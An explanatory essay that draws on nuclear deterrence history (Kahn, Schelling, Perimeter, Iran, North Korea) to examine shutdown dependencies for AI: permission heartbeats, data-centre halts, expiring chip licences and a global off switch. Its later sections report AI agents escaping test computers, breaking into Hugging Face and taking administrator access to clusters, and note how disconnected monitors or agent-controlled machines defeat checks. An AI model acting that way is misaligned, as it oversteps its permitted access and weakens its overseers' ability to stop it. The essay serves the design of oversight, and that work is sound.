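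The state could switch the device on only in crises. If crises fill a tenth of the year and the device still provides two-thirds of its benefit, that benefit is 0.01L and the expected harm from accidents is 0.002L, so the device is worth having. But this assumes that accidents are no more likely in a crisis than on a quiet day. Schelling thought they were more likely, because forces on alert have more reason to act quickly and are more prone to misread what they see. If accidents were five times as likely in a crisis, the expected harm would rise to 0.01L and cancel the benefit.

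The strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic punishment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The passage, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a device that costs perhaps $10 billion and can destroy all human life. Its builders bury it thousands of feet underground and link it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

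According to a paper on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three qualities. It is also cheap, at about a fifth of what Schelling says the United States spent on defence each year in the 1960s.

Kahn still rejected the machine, though many critics thought he was enthusiastic about it after the film *Dr. Strangelove* parodied it. His main objection was that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". By the calculation above, if an accident caused a loss of 100L instead of 2L, the device would be worth having only if accidents happened less than once in about 6,700 years. Its owners could make accidents rarer by requiring more explosions to trigger it, but an enemy who knew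 the threshold could then explode more bombs without triggering it, and even Kahn's threshold of five would allow four.

Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine, so the two countries could not both comply. Commitment helps the side that commits first and tells the other. If both sides commit before either learns of the other's commitment, neither can back down.

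Putting people in charge of the machine did not satisfy Kahn either. He thought no government would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals power over everyone's life. He was more worried about what he called a homicide pact, in which each side arranges for an attack to lead automatically to both sides' destruction. He wrote that practical people objected less to this because the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them.

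### Leaving something to chance

A state that cannot convince its enemy that it would certainly respond can instead threaten a risk of disaster. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state does something that might lead to disaster through an accident, a false alarm or somebody else's mistake, and it cannot fully control whether this happens. The enemy only has to believe that events could get out of control, even if it doubts that anyone would choose mutual destruction.

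Schelling illustrates this with a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and tells him to throw the gun out of the window. The car might crash before the hitchhiker has understood the demand, so the driver needs a speed that is frightening but probably survivable for a minute. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not threaten the hitchhiker.

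Limited war can work the same way. Suppose American troops resist a small Soviet advance, and the fighting has a one-in-twenty chance of growing into an all-out nuclear war. The Soviet Union may withdraw to escape that risk. If it has misjudged the Americans and keeps going, both countries still have a 95% chance of avoiding all-out war. If the United States had instead threatened certain all-out war, it would now have to start one or admit it was bluffing.

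Threats sometimes fail, so the best threat is often the smallest one that works. Suppose the defender scores 1 for deterring an attack, 0 for suffering one without retaliating and −20 for retaliating, and the attacker has a 10% chance of ignoring the threat however large it is, perhaps because the message never arrived. Threatening certain retaliation has an average value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, so the defender would do better to make no threat. A 15% chance of retaliation is still enough to deter the attacker with G of 10 and D of 100, and threatening it has an average value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 20, or 0.6.

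A smaller threat may also cause fewer accidents. Schelling compares choosing a threat to choosing a watchdog. If the dogs keenest to bite burglars are also the keenest to bite passers-by, the owner should want one only just fierce enough to deter burglars.

The danger grows if a state uses such threats repeatedly. If each crisis carries a 5% risk of all-out war, the chance of at least one such war is better than even after fourteen crises. Getting through the early ones proves little about the risk, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette, Schelling points out, doesn't show that the game is safe.

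### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were killed, but did not tell the United States about it. Nicholas Thompson, the journalist who described the system in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), contrasted this secrecy with American practice in an interview published by KPBS (2009). The United States had kept aircraft in the air around the clock for a similar purpose, and it told the Soviets about them to deter an attack.

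The Soviets kept Perimeter secret in part because they were habitually secretive and feared that the Americans would disable it if they knew about it, according to Thompson's remarks in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The fear was reasonable because, as Schelling had already noticed, the evidence needed to prove that a weapon exists may also help an enemy defend against it.

More surprisingly, Yarynich, the former Perimeter developer, and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said that the Soviets had built Perimeter to deter themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that it would "cool down all these hotheads" who might launch too early in a crisis. Yarynich told Thompson that it removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

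Launch on warning means firing missiles when radar or satellites report an attack but before any warheads land. Suppose a Soviet leader receives an alarm and thinks it is 60% likely to be real. He considers starting a war by mistake and dying without retaliating equally bad. Launching carries a 40% chance of the first and waiting carries a 60% chance of the second, so he launches.

If he now has a backup that will retaliate 80% of the time after a real attack kills him, waiting carries only a 12% chance of failing to retaliate, because the alarm has to be real and the backup has to fail. He switches the backup on and waits. If the alarm is false, no bombs fall and nobody launches.

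A secret system cannot deter a foreign enemy. Washington had never heard of Perimeter, so the system did not raise Washington's estimate of q. This does not undermine Yarynich's argument, which requires only that the Soviet leaders knew about the system and trusted it.

His argument has other weaknesses. It describes what the designers hoped for, which is not evidence that any Soviet leader waited because of Perimeter. A leader also had to believe that the officers in the bunker would fire. In the example above, a leader who thought they would fire less than a third of the time would go back to launching on warning. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

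Keeping Perimeter secret may also have made Soviet leaders less safe. American planners who thought that a decapitation strike would prevent retaliation had more reason to prepare one, and those preparations gave Moscow more to fear during an alarm. Announcing Perimeter without revealing where its parts were might have discouraged such preparations, but the Soviets would still have had to prove that the system was real.

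Even so, Yarynich identified a benefit that the simple deterrence game leaves out. Detecting nuclear explosions on one's own territory is easier than interpreting a radar screen, so a system that waits for explosions may prevent more mistaken launches than it causes. Whether Perimeter did so depends on how often leaders would otherwise have launched on a false alarm, which nobody knows.

### Hostages can also support promises

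A promise can be as hard to believe as a threat, because the person who makes it may later prefer to break it. A hostage can make the promise easier to believe. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson associates credible threats with conflict, where one side acts alone to gain an advantage. He associates credible commitments with alliances and trade, where the parties make them to each other to protect their relationship.

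Both kinds mostly involve investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. Suppose a carmaker asks a supplier to build a factory for a part that fits only its cars. Once the factory is built, the carmaker could save £1.5 million by breaking the contract and demanding a lower price, since nobody else wants the part. The supplier foresees this and refuses to build.

The carmaker can solve the problem by handing over a £2 million deposit, which it will lose if it breaks the contract. Cheating would then cost it £500,000 more than it would gain. The deposit would also compensate the supplier if the carmaker cheated anyway, and a carmaker planning to cheat would be less willing to pay it. The deposit serves as a hostage, which the carmaker gives willingly because it wants the parts.

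The arrangement creates a new temptation for the supplier to invent a breach and keep the money. Ideally, a hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, which reduces this temptation, but such a hostage also provides little compensation for a real breach. The two companies could instead ask a bank to hold the deposit. The holder of a human hostage may also doubt how much the giver values that person. Schelling remarks that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her.

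Schelling proposed, not quite seriously, that the United States could reassure the Soviet Union by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. Each class would arrive before the previous one left, so an American surprise attack would always kill American children. Leaving cities undefended has much the same effect, since each side can then kill the other's people where they live. Schelling described a stable balance of terror as a total exchange of hostages, provided that neither side's surprise attack could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

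The carmaker chose to risk its own money and could have refused. The children in the Russian kindergarten would have had no say, and the people in the undefended cities had none, even if the exchange made them safer. People who depend on an AI system that somebody else can stop could have chosen that risk, as the carmaker did, or could have had no say in it.

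## What happened when such arrangements were invoked or tested?

No country has fired nuclear weapons because its forces lost contact with their commanders. The evidence on how such arrangements work therefore comes from less direct cases: a conventional war in Iran, a Soviet false alarm, a North Korean law and an exchange of threats on social media.

Supporters of these arrangements can make three claims: that forces will keep fighting after their leaders die, that this prospect deters enemies from attacking the leaders, and that somebody can stop the response once it has begun. The first can easily be true when the other two are false. Forces may respond as planned to an attack that the arrangement failed to deter, and they may then keep fighting because the only person who can call them off is unreachable.

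### Iran after Khamenei

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on all matters of state. They also killed Mohammad Pakpour, who led the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of the armed forces.

Iran had prepared for such an attack by predelegating authority over conventional weapons. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), the Guards announced a doctrine called "mosaic defence" in 2005, after studying wars in which American strikes had quickly paralysed centralised governments. They reorganised into 31 commands, one per province, each with its own intelligence, weapons and chain of command. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy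 To Boost Defenses*, says each command can keep fighting if it loses contact with Tehran.

Iran fired about 170 ballistic missiles at Israel on the first day of the war. On the second day, two drones reached the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One hit foreign workers' housing and injured one worker, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, The Jerusalem Post reported.

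Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, told Al Jazeera the same day that the attack on Oman "was not our choice". In the fullest version of his remarks, in Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026), he said the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. But he said military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

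If Araghchi was right, Iranian units fought on without orders from the centre. Some analysts drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same missile fire. Two days into the war, Kasapoğlu (2026) argued in *The Next 72 Hours in Iran* that long-range salvos against several countries require secure communications, working supply lines and disciplined crews, so their persistence "signals continuity of command". Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the firing implied the command system still worked, at least for the moment.

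The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kasapoğlu lists authority given in advance among the things missile crews need, and also argues that the Guards had been running military affairs for years without Khamenei's daily involvement. On that view, the missile force no longer depended on Khamenei when the strikes killed him.

Signs of coordination are better evidence than continued fire of whether a headquarters was still directing Iranian units, because isolated units would also keep firing. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted at least 20 barrages against Israel on 28 February but only four over the following day. It also noted that a drone reached Israel separately from any wave of missiles, although sending them together would have strained Israel's defences more. The institute concluded that Iranian units might be struggling to coordinate large attacks.

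Lost launchers could also explain part of the drop. According to Kasapoğlu, Israeli sources said 36 hours of air strikes had destroyed about half of Iran's mobile launchers. The number of barrages fell by four-fifths, which is more than that loss would suggest, but barrages differ in size, and some crews may have been hiding or saving missiles.

When Israel killed several Iranian commanders on the first day of the June 2025 war, the disruption delayed Iran's retaliation, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In February 2026 the attackers killed more important people, yet Iran fired back the same day. Better advance instructions could explain the difference, but so could eight months of preparation for a second attack, and two wars are too few to separate these explanations.

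Five weeks into the war, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute in London said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders but still needed some command infrastructure. Missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, since the enemy could intercept radios and mobile phones. This account seems the most plausible. Iran kept firing missiles for at least five weeks despite the killing of its leaders, but it is unclear how much this was due to instructions given in advance and how much to a headquarters that could still send orders by messenger.

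Araghchi's own testimony is weak evidence either way, because blaming isolated units was a convenient excuse for hitting a mediator. In The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation*, he later insisted instead that Iran was aiming only at American bases, interests and military installations in the region, and offered to review the incidents with neighbouring governments. On 18 March, in an interview reported by Dawn (2026), he said that "the system continued" after Khamenei's death and immediately supplied a replacement. By then he was clearly describing a country that still had a central leadership, although a government can replace its leader and still be out of touch with a drone crew.

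Iran's mosaic defence doctrine had been public for two decades, but it did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking the country's leaders. They may have doubted that the doctrine would work, or expected it to work and judged the retaliation bearable. If they judged it bearable, the attack is weak evidence about nuclear deterrence, because an attacker willing to accept hundreds of conventional missiles might not accept one nuclear warhead.

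The evidence that Iran could stop its forces is also poor. Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Experts told RFE/RL that decentralised units were more likely to make uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors, which might explain some of the hits on hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf.

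A ceasefire order would be the best test of whether the centre could still control its units. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in mid-June, but it began to fall apart within days as each accused the other of violations, according to PBS's *Iran claims a strike on a U.S. ship*. These accusations do not show whether any Iranian unit ignored an order or never received one.

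This uncertainty harms a government even if its forces obey perfectly. A foreign minister who says that his units are out of reach may escape blame for one drone strike, but he also gives his enemies a reason to doubt any promise to stop. If they can't trust that promise, they gain little by giving in.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board.

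Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would advise the country's leaders. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

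A calculation with invented numbers shows why Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and that the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then about 99% of alarms are false. If half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in twenty begins that way, seeing five missiles lowers the chance of a real attack from about 1% to about 0.1%. Petrov had no such figures and later described his decision as roughly a fifty-fifty guess.

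If he had believed the computer, his superiors might still have waited and avoided a catastrophe, because they would also have seen that radar had not confirmed the launches. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with a trained officer telling them that an attack had begun.

The Petrov case shows that a person who is allowed to doubt a sensor can correct it. But the safeguard depended heavily on who was on shift. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. His reasoning would also have led him to report a false alarm if the Americans had started a real war with a few missiles aimed at Moscow.

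Perimeter was not involved, since it had not yet entered service. This false alarm would not have triggered it anyway, because its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and there were none. The night at Serpukhov-15 was closer to the situation that Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, had in mind when he argued that a backup would let leaders wait out a doubtful warning.

Petrov also had an easier task than an officer in the Perimeter bunker would have. He had to decide whether to pass on a warning before anyone had ordered a response, and he could telephone people who knew more than he did. The bunker officers would act only after losing contact with those people, and nobody could revoke a launch order once their command rockets had broadcast it. His success is therefore evidence that people can prevent a mistaken response from starting, but not that they can stop one already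 under way.

### North Korea's automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law giving Kim Jong Un sole authority over the use of its nuclear forces (Davenport, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, 2022). The law also provides that if an attack by hostile forces puts the command and control of the nuclear forces "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States had simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises.

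The clause addresses a problem that Kim's style of government creates. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026), North Korea has an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. If only Kim can order their use, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by killing him. To prevent this, he has to arrange for somebody or something else to be able to trigger their use if he is killed, and every way of doing so carries a risk.

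*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an essay on 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, sets out Kim's options for nuclear retaliation if he is killed or loses contact with his forces. He could name a successor, but an heir with nuclear authority might become a rival, or might choose not to retaliate after Kim's death in order to save his own life. Kim could let military commanders fire if they lost contact with him. That would make the forces readier, but officers with little information might misjudge the situation, and Kim replaces his senior commanders so often that he seems not to trust them. He might give this kind of authority only to elite units with short-range weapons and keep control of the long-range missiles himself.

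An order prepared in advance avoids sharing power while Kim is alive. According to the essay, it is the closest match to the 2022 law but creates a single point of failure. Enemies who doubt that the order would reach the missile crews have more reason to target Kim. If Kim shares that doubt, he has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before he loses the chance.

"Automatically" need not mean that a machine would launch the missiles. The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him from decision to execution. According to the 38 North essay, this suggests that people are involved, but they would probably pass on a prepared order rather than reconsider it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also doubted that North Korea had an automated system. He suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation'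 fears shine through* that a senior party official might release the weapons by confirming that Kim had died in a conflict.

The law's trigger is much broader than Perimeter's because it requires only an attack that endangers the command system, not a nuclear explosion. If South Korean artillery answered a border clash and happened to cut a military cable, a nervous officer in Pyongyang could decide that the condition had been met. The clause also requires nothing like the hours or days of checking that a British submarine captain must complete.

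Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's national diplomatic academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. He adds that the law requires the forces to be ready to launch in any circumstances, although North Korea's safeguards are probably poor. South Korea has a plan called Kill Chain for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack looks imminent. The North Korean law allows a first strike on similar grounds. In a crisis, each side could mistake the other's precautions for the start of an attack and so have a reason to strike first.

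North Korea amended its constitution on 23 March 2026. According to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026), the South Korean government released a text in May, and North Korea posted its own in November, which confirmed the earlier reports. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un. In the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), he "may" pass the power to use them to the state's nuclear command body. Sputnik's *朝鮮首次公佈新憲法，承認存在朝韓兩個國家* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, describes the same power in the November version.

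Article 89 does not mention an automatic strike. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (2026) presented the sentence from the 2022 law as if it were a new constitutional provision. The Institute for the Study of War's own commentary also uses "should" instead of "may" at one point, which would turn Kim's option into an instruction.

The article is closer to predelegation than to a doomsday machine, because Kim can decide whether, when and on what terms to hand over authority. It probably does not mark a change in practice. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes it as a public statement of plans that have most likely existed for years. The 2022 law is a separate text and may still apply. The two could be compatible if Kim delegated only the power to carry out a prepared plan. An enemy cannot tell from either document whether the officers would have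 any choice.

Both texts are good evidence of what Kim wants Washington and Seoul to believe, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if he died. No attack on him has tested the arrangement, and the outcome would depend on communications, equipment and frightened officers, none of which outsiders have been able to observe.

### Medvedev and the submarines

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and the deputy chairman of its Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in a public dispute with President Trump. On 29 July Trump gave Russia ten days to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine or face tariffs. Medvedev had been mocking Trump's ultimatums online, and Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be" (DW, 2025).

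On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. Reuters' *Trump orders nuclear submarines moved after Russian 'provocative statements'* (2025) reports that the Navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved. American officials had earlier told Reuters that they did not regard Medvedev's comments as a serious threat. Shelton's *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025) reports that on 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that American submarines were always on alert anyway and that everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric.

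Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist, calls Trump's announcement "cheap talk" in CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*. She means that it took little effort and that nobody could check it, since missile submarines are useful precisely because enemies cannot find them. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Reuters that the submarines did not need to move, because some are always in position to hit Russia.

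Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, disagrees. He considers the announcement a calculated warning against Russian nuclear threats, and thinks its careful wording, which gave Medvedev's title correctly, points to help from Trump's national security staff. He believes the order probably improved the submarines' readiness a little, although he accepts that outsiders do not know what changed.

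Even if Lavikainen is right about the submarines, we learn almost nothing about Perimeter from the exchange. Medvedev was not one of the three officials with nuclear briefcases. His threat also had little to do with the dispute, because Perimeter is meant to respond to a nuclear attack that cuts off Russia's leaders, and Trump was threatening tariffs. Trump kept his deadline, and Moscow gave no sign that it would meet it.

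The episode does show that a reference to an automatic weapon can draw a response from a person who is free to choose any option. Kristensen warned that Trump's reply created a "commitment trap" by encouraging people to expect that he might turn to nuclear weapons if tensions grew. A president who has answered a social media post with submarines may feel he has to do more when Russia moves actual weapons. Williams doubts that a post can escalate a crisis by itself, but thinks vague messages are more dangerous when time is short and neither side trusts the other.

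### Why successful deterrence leaves little trace

Successful deterrence is hard to confirm, because an attack might not happen for many other reasons. The enemy may never have planned one, or may have feared a conventional war, an ally's anger or the next election. But everybody can see when deterrence fails, as it did in Tehran.

Nobody has tried to kill Kim with a military strike since he announced the automatic clause in 2022, but this is only weak evidence that the clause deters strikes. Suppose the chance of such a strike is 2% a year if the clause has no effect and 0.5% a year if it deters. The chance of four years without a strike is then 92% in the first case and 98% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the clause deters strikes at just under 52%. Even forty years without a strike would raise it only to about 65%.

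These figures probably overstate the clause's effect, because they are based on the assumption that nothing else changed. During those years, North Korea was also building more weapons and finding new ways to deliver them, and either development could have made an attack less attractive.

Records from the American side would be much better evidence. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that the Trump administration privately reviewed and updated its plans for a decapitation strike on North Korea during the tensions of 2017. If a later document showed that American planners dropped such a strike because they expected automatic retaliation, it would be real evidence that Kim's law deters attack. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, and a planner who rejected the idea in conversation may never have written it down.

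## How can an AI system be made to stop when its controllers fall silent?

Bomber crews and submarine captains had to work out for themselves what silence meant, but an AI system runs on machines that can check for a signal automatically. Its controllers could build this check into the software that carries out the system's actions, the data centre that houses it or the chips that do its calculations. Governments could also agree on a way to stop dangerous AI everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calls this an "Off Switch".

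| Where | Signal | Sender | Default on silence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | A message that extends permission to act | The developer, or the company using the agent | The agent takes no further actions | Possible with ordinary software |
| Data centre | A link to a central control system, or a timer that someone resets | The operator | Jobs stop, or the power goes off | OpenAI has a version that depends on a machine rather than a person |
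| Chip | A signed licence with an expiry date | A manufacturer, company or government | The chip stops or slows down | Proposed |
| International off switch | An order to halt | A government, a UN body or a group of states | AI work continues | On a research agenda, with no detailed design |

### Software and data centres

An AI agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. Before each action, that program could check whether the controllers' permission has expired. Suppose the controllers send a message every ten minutes, and each message gives permission for the next twenty. If the messages stop, the model can go on proposing actions, but the program will stop carrying them out within twenty minutes.

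This check doesn't need the model's cooperation, which is useful because models do not reliably stop by themselves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated test computers in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, but the agents rarely gave up, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, but an outside check would still work if that training failed.

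Stopping an agent between two actions can leave a job half done. If the agent was moving a company's records to a new server, it might have deleted some of the old copies before finishing the new ones. A better default would be for the agent to refuse new work but take a few approved steps to finish or undo the current job.

The check also has to run on a computer the agent does not control. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an administrator can usually change a cluster's software. This is one reason to put a dependency further from the agent, in the systems that run the whole data centre.

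OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar system for the company's research models. This central system tracks every job in which those models produce output, including training, testing and data processing, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere, and if Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output also stops.

That last feature makes Control Room a shutdown dependency, but the controller is a computer system. If everyone at OpenAI disappeared while Control Room stayed up, the jobs would presumably continue. OpenAI could make the jobs depend on people by having Control Room prompt someone on duty to confirm every few hours that the work should continue.

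A cruder arrangement would be a timer that cuts the data centre's power unless somebody on site resets it every week. Cutting the power stops everything in the building, whatever software is running. That includes unrelated work, and any job loses what it has done since it last saved. Copies of the system in other buildings keep running.

### Alarms that need an answer

Control Room acts quickly once somebody has decided to use it, but the decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If OpenAI still keeps to those limits, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt, and Control Room's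 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time.

A small change would turn this procedure into a shutdown dependency. Control Room could pause the job automatically if nobody had cleared the alert by the end of the second half-hour. The system would need an answer only after an alarm, so a network fault at any other time would not stop the job. According to Yarynich, Perimeter worked in a similar order, checking its links to the General Staff only after it had found signs of a nuclear explosion. If monitoring raised 20 false alarms a year and staff could not be reached for one in twenty of them, there would be one false stop a year.

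However, a dependency that starts with an alarm protects only against what the monitoring detects. OpenAI uses programs to monitor its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the hacking tests in July. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI wants to rely less on people answering alarms. Its August account of the incident gives the "end goal" as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The article dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply that day (2026) dates it to 31 August. Deccan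 Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* adds that OpenAI promised to monitor its systems' behaviour more closely and said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Casar called the response insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

At least one automatic stop was in place by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online.

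A shutdown dependency stops a job when an expected signal, such as a regular all-clear from a monitor, fails to arrive. A tripwire stops a job only when something bad is detected, so the job keeps running if its monitor is disconnected. Casar asks about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which he says OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied. If a job needed the monitor's all-clear to continue, disconnecting the monitor would stop it.

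Neither arrangement helps much when the controllers are present but misunderstand what is happening. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let its tests continue both times. Staff who wanted the tests to continue would also have kept sending a heartbeat.

A slower dependency might have made the controllers look harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on their most advanced models. If a run couldn't continue until one person had written this documentation and another had approved it, the run would stop if either fell silent. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI says it is still working towards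 full safety cases, meaning complete arguments from evidence about the risk.

### Chips with expiring licences

A dependency in the chip would apply regardless of who owned the chip or what software it was running. This is its main attraction for people worried about stolen or smuggled hardware, or about data centres that refuse to respond. Nitzberg's one-minute messages and Petrie's proposed chips both work at this level.

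A chip could be designed to need a licence that expires. The manufacturer stores a public key in each chip, which lets the chip check a digital signature but not produce one. The licensing authority keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a new licence at regular intervals, such as every month. The licence is a short message that names the chip and gives a new expiry date. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until that date. If no new licence has arrived by then, the chip stops or slows to a speed too low for advanced AI.

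The licence must also be fresh, or an old one could be reused indefinitely. One solution is for the chip to generate a random number whenever it asks for a licence and to accept only a reply that contains that number. The chip also needs a clock that keeps time when the power is off. Instead of using a clock, the licence could cover a fixed amount of computing. A month's worth would last two months on a chip that was busy half the time. The timeout would then depend on work done, much as the timeout for American bombers in 1958 depended on how far they had flown.

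A monthly licence doesn't need a permanent network connection. Somebody could carry it into an isolated data centre on a memory stick, and if a delivery failed, there would be days to try again. But a monthly licence also allows a long period without supervision. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board by 8 July 2026, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters on 12 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. A chip with a 30-day licence issued at the start of the month would have kept running throughout.

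A monthly licence is therefore a poor defence against an agent that gets out of control over a weekend, but a reasonable one against hardware that is permanently out of its controllers' reach. It would take years to have much effect, because the circuitry has to be built into new chips and the old ones would keep working without licences until their owners replaced them. Whoever held the private key could also stop every licensed chip in the world by not issuing licences for a month.

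### A halt for the whole world

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, defines an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The agenda calls for governments to build this infrastructure before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary, so that the option exists.

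An off switch would have several levels, which might differ in how long they last or what kinds of AI work they cover. The simplest version might cover only the United States. The rest of the design is almost entirely undecided. Barnett and Scher write that plans for an off switch "currently don't have a concrete goal". They ask, among other things, who should control it, what the chain of command should be, and whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do so.

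Barnett and Scher think an off switch carries less risk of authoritarian control than other routes to a worldwide halt, because a treaty could bind every country to the same rules. A halt imposed by one dominant country would have no such check. But they leave open how to secure the switch against illegitimate power grabs, and how far their argument reassures depends on the answer. They also suggest that hackers could use the switch, or that a misaligned AI could use it to shut down other AI systems.

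Europe already has some of the necessary legal powers. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Act may not apply to the model behind the July break-in, because OpenAI says it never put that model on the market.

Both the Commission's power and the proposed off switch are kill switches, which leave AI running if nobody uses them. Barnett and Scher worry about late orders and costly false alarms, but an authority might also be unable to give an order at all. If the Security Council were in charge and its five permanent members kept their vetoes, any one of them that profited from AI could block a halt indefinitely. If the world's AI chips instead needed a monthly licence that the Council had to vote to renew, one veto would stop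 them all.

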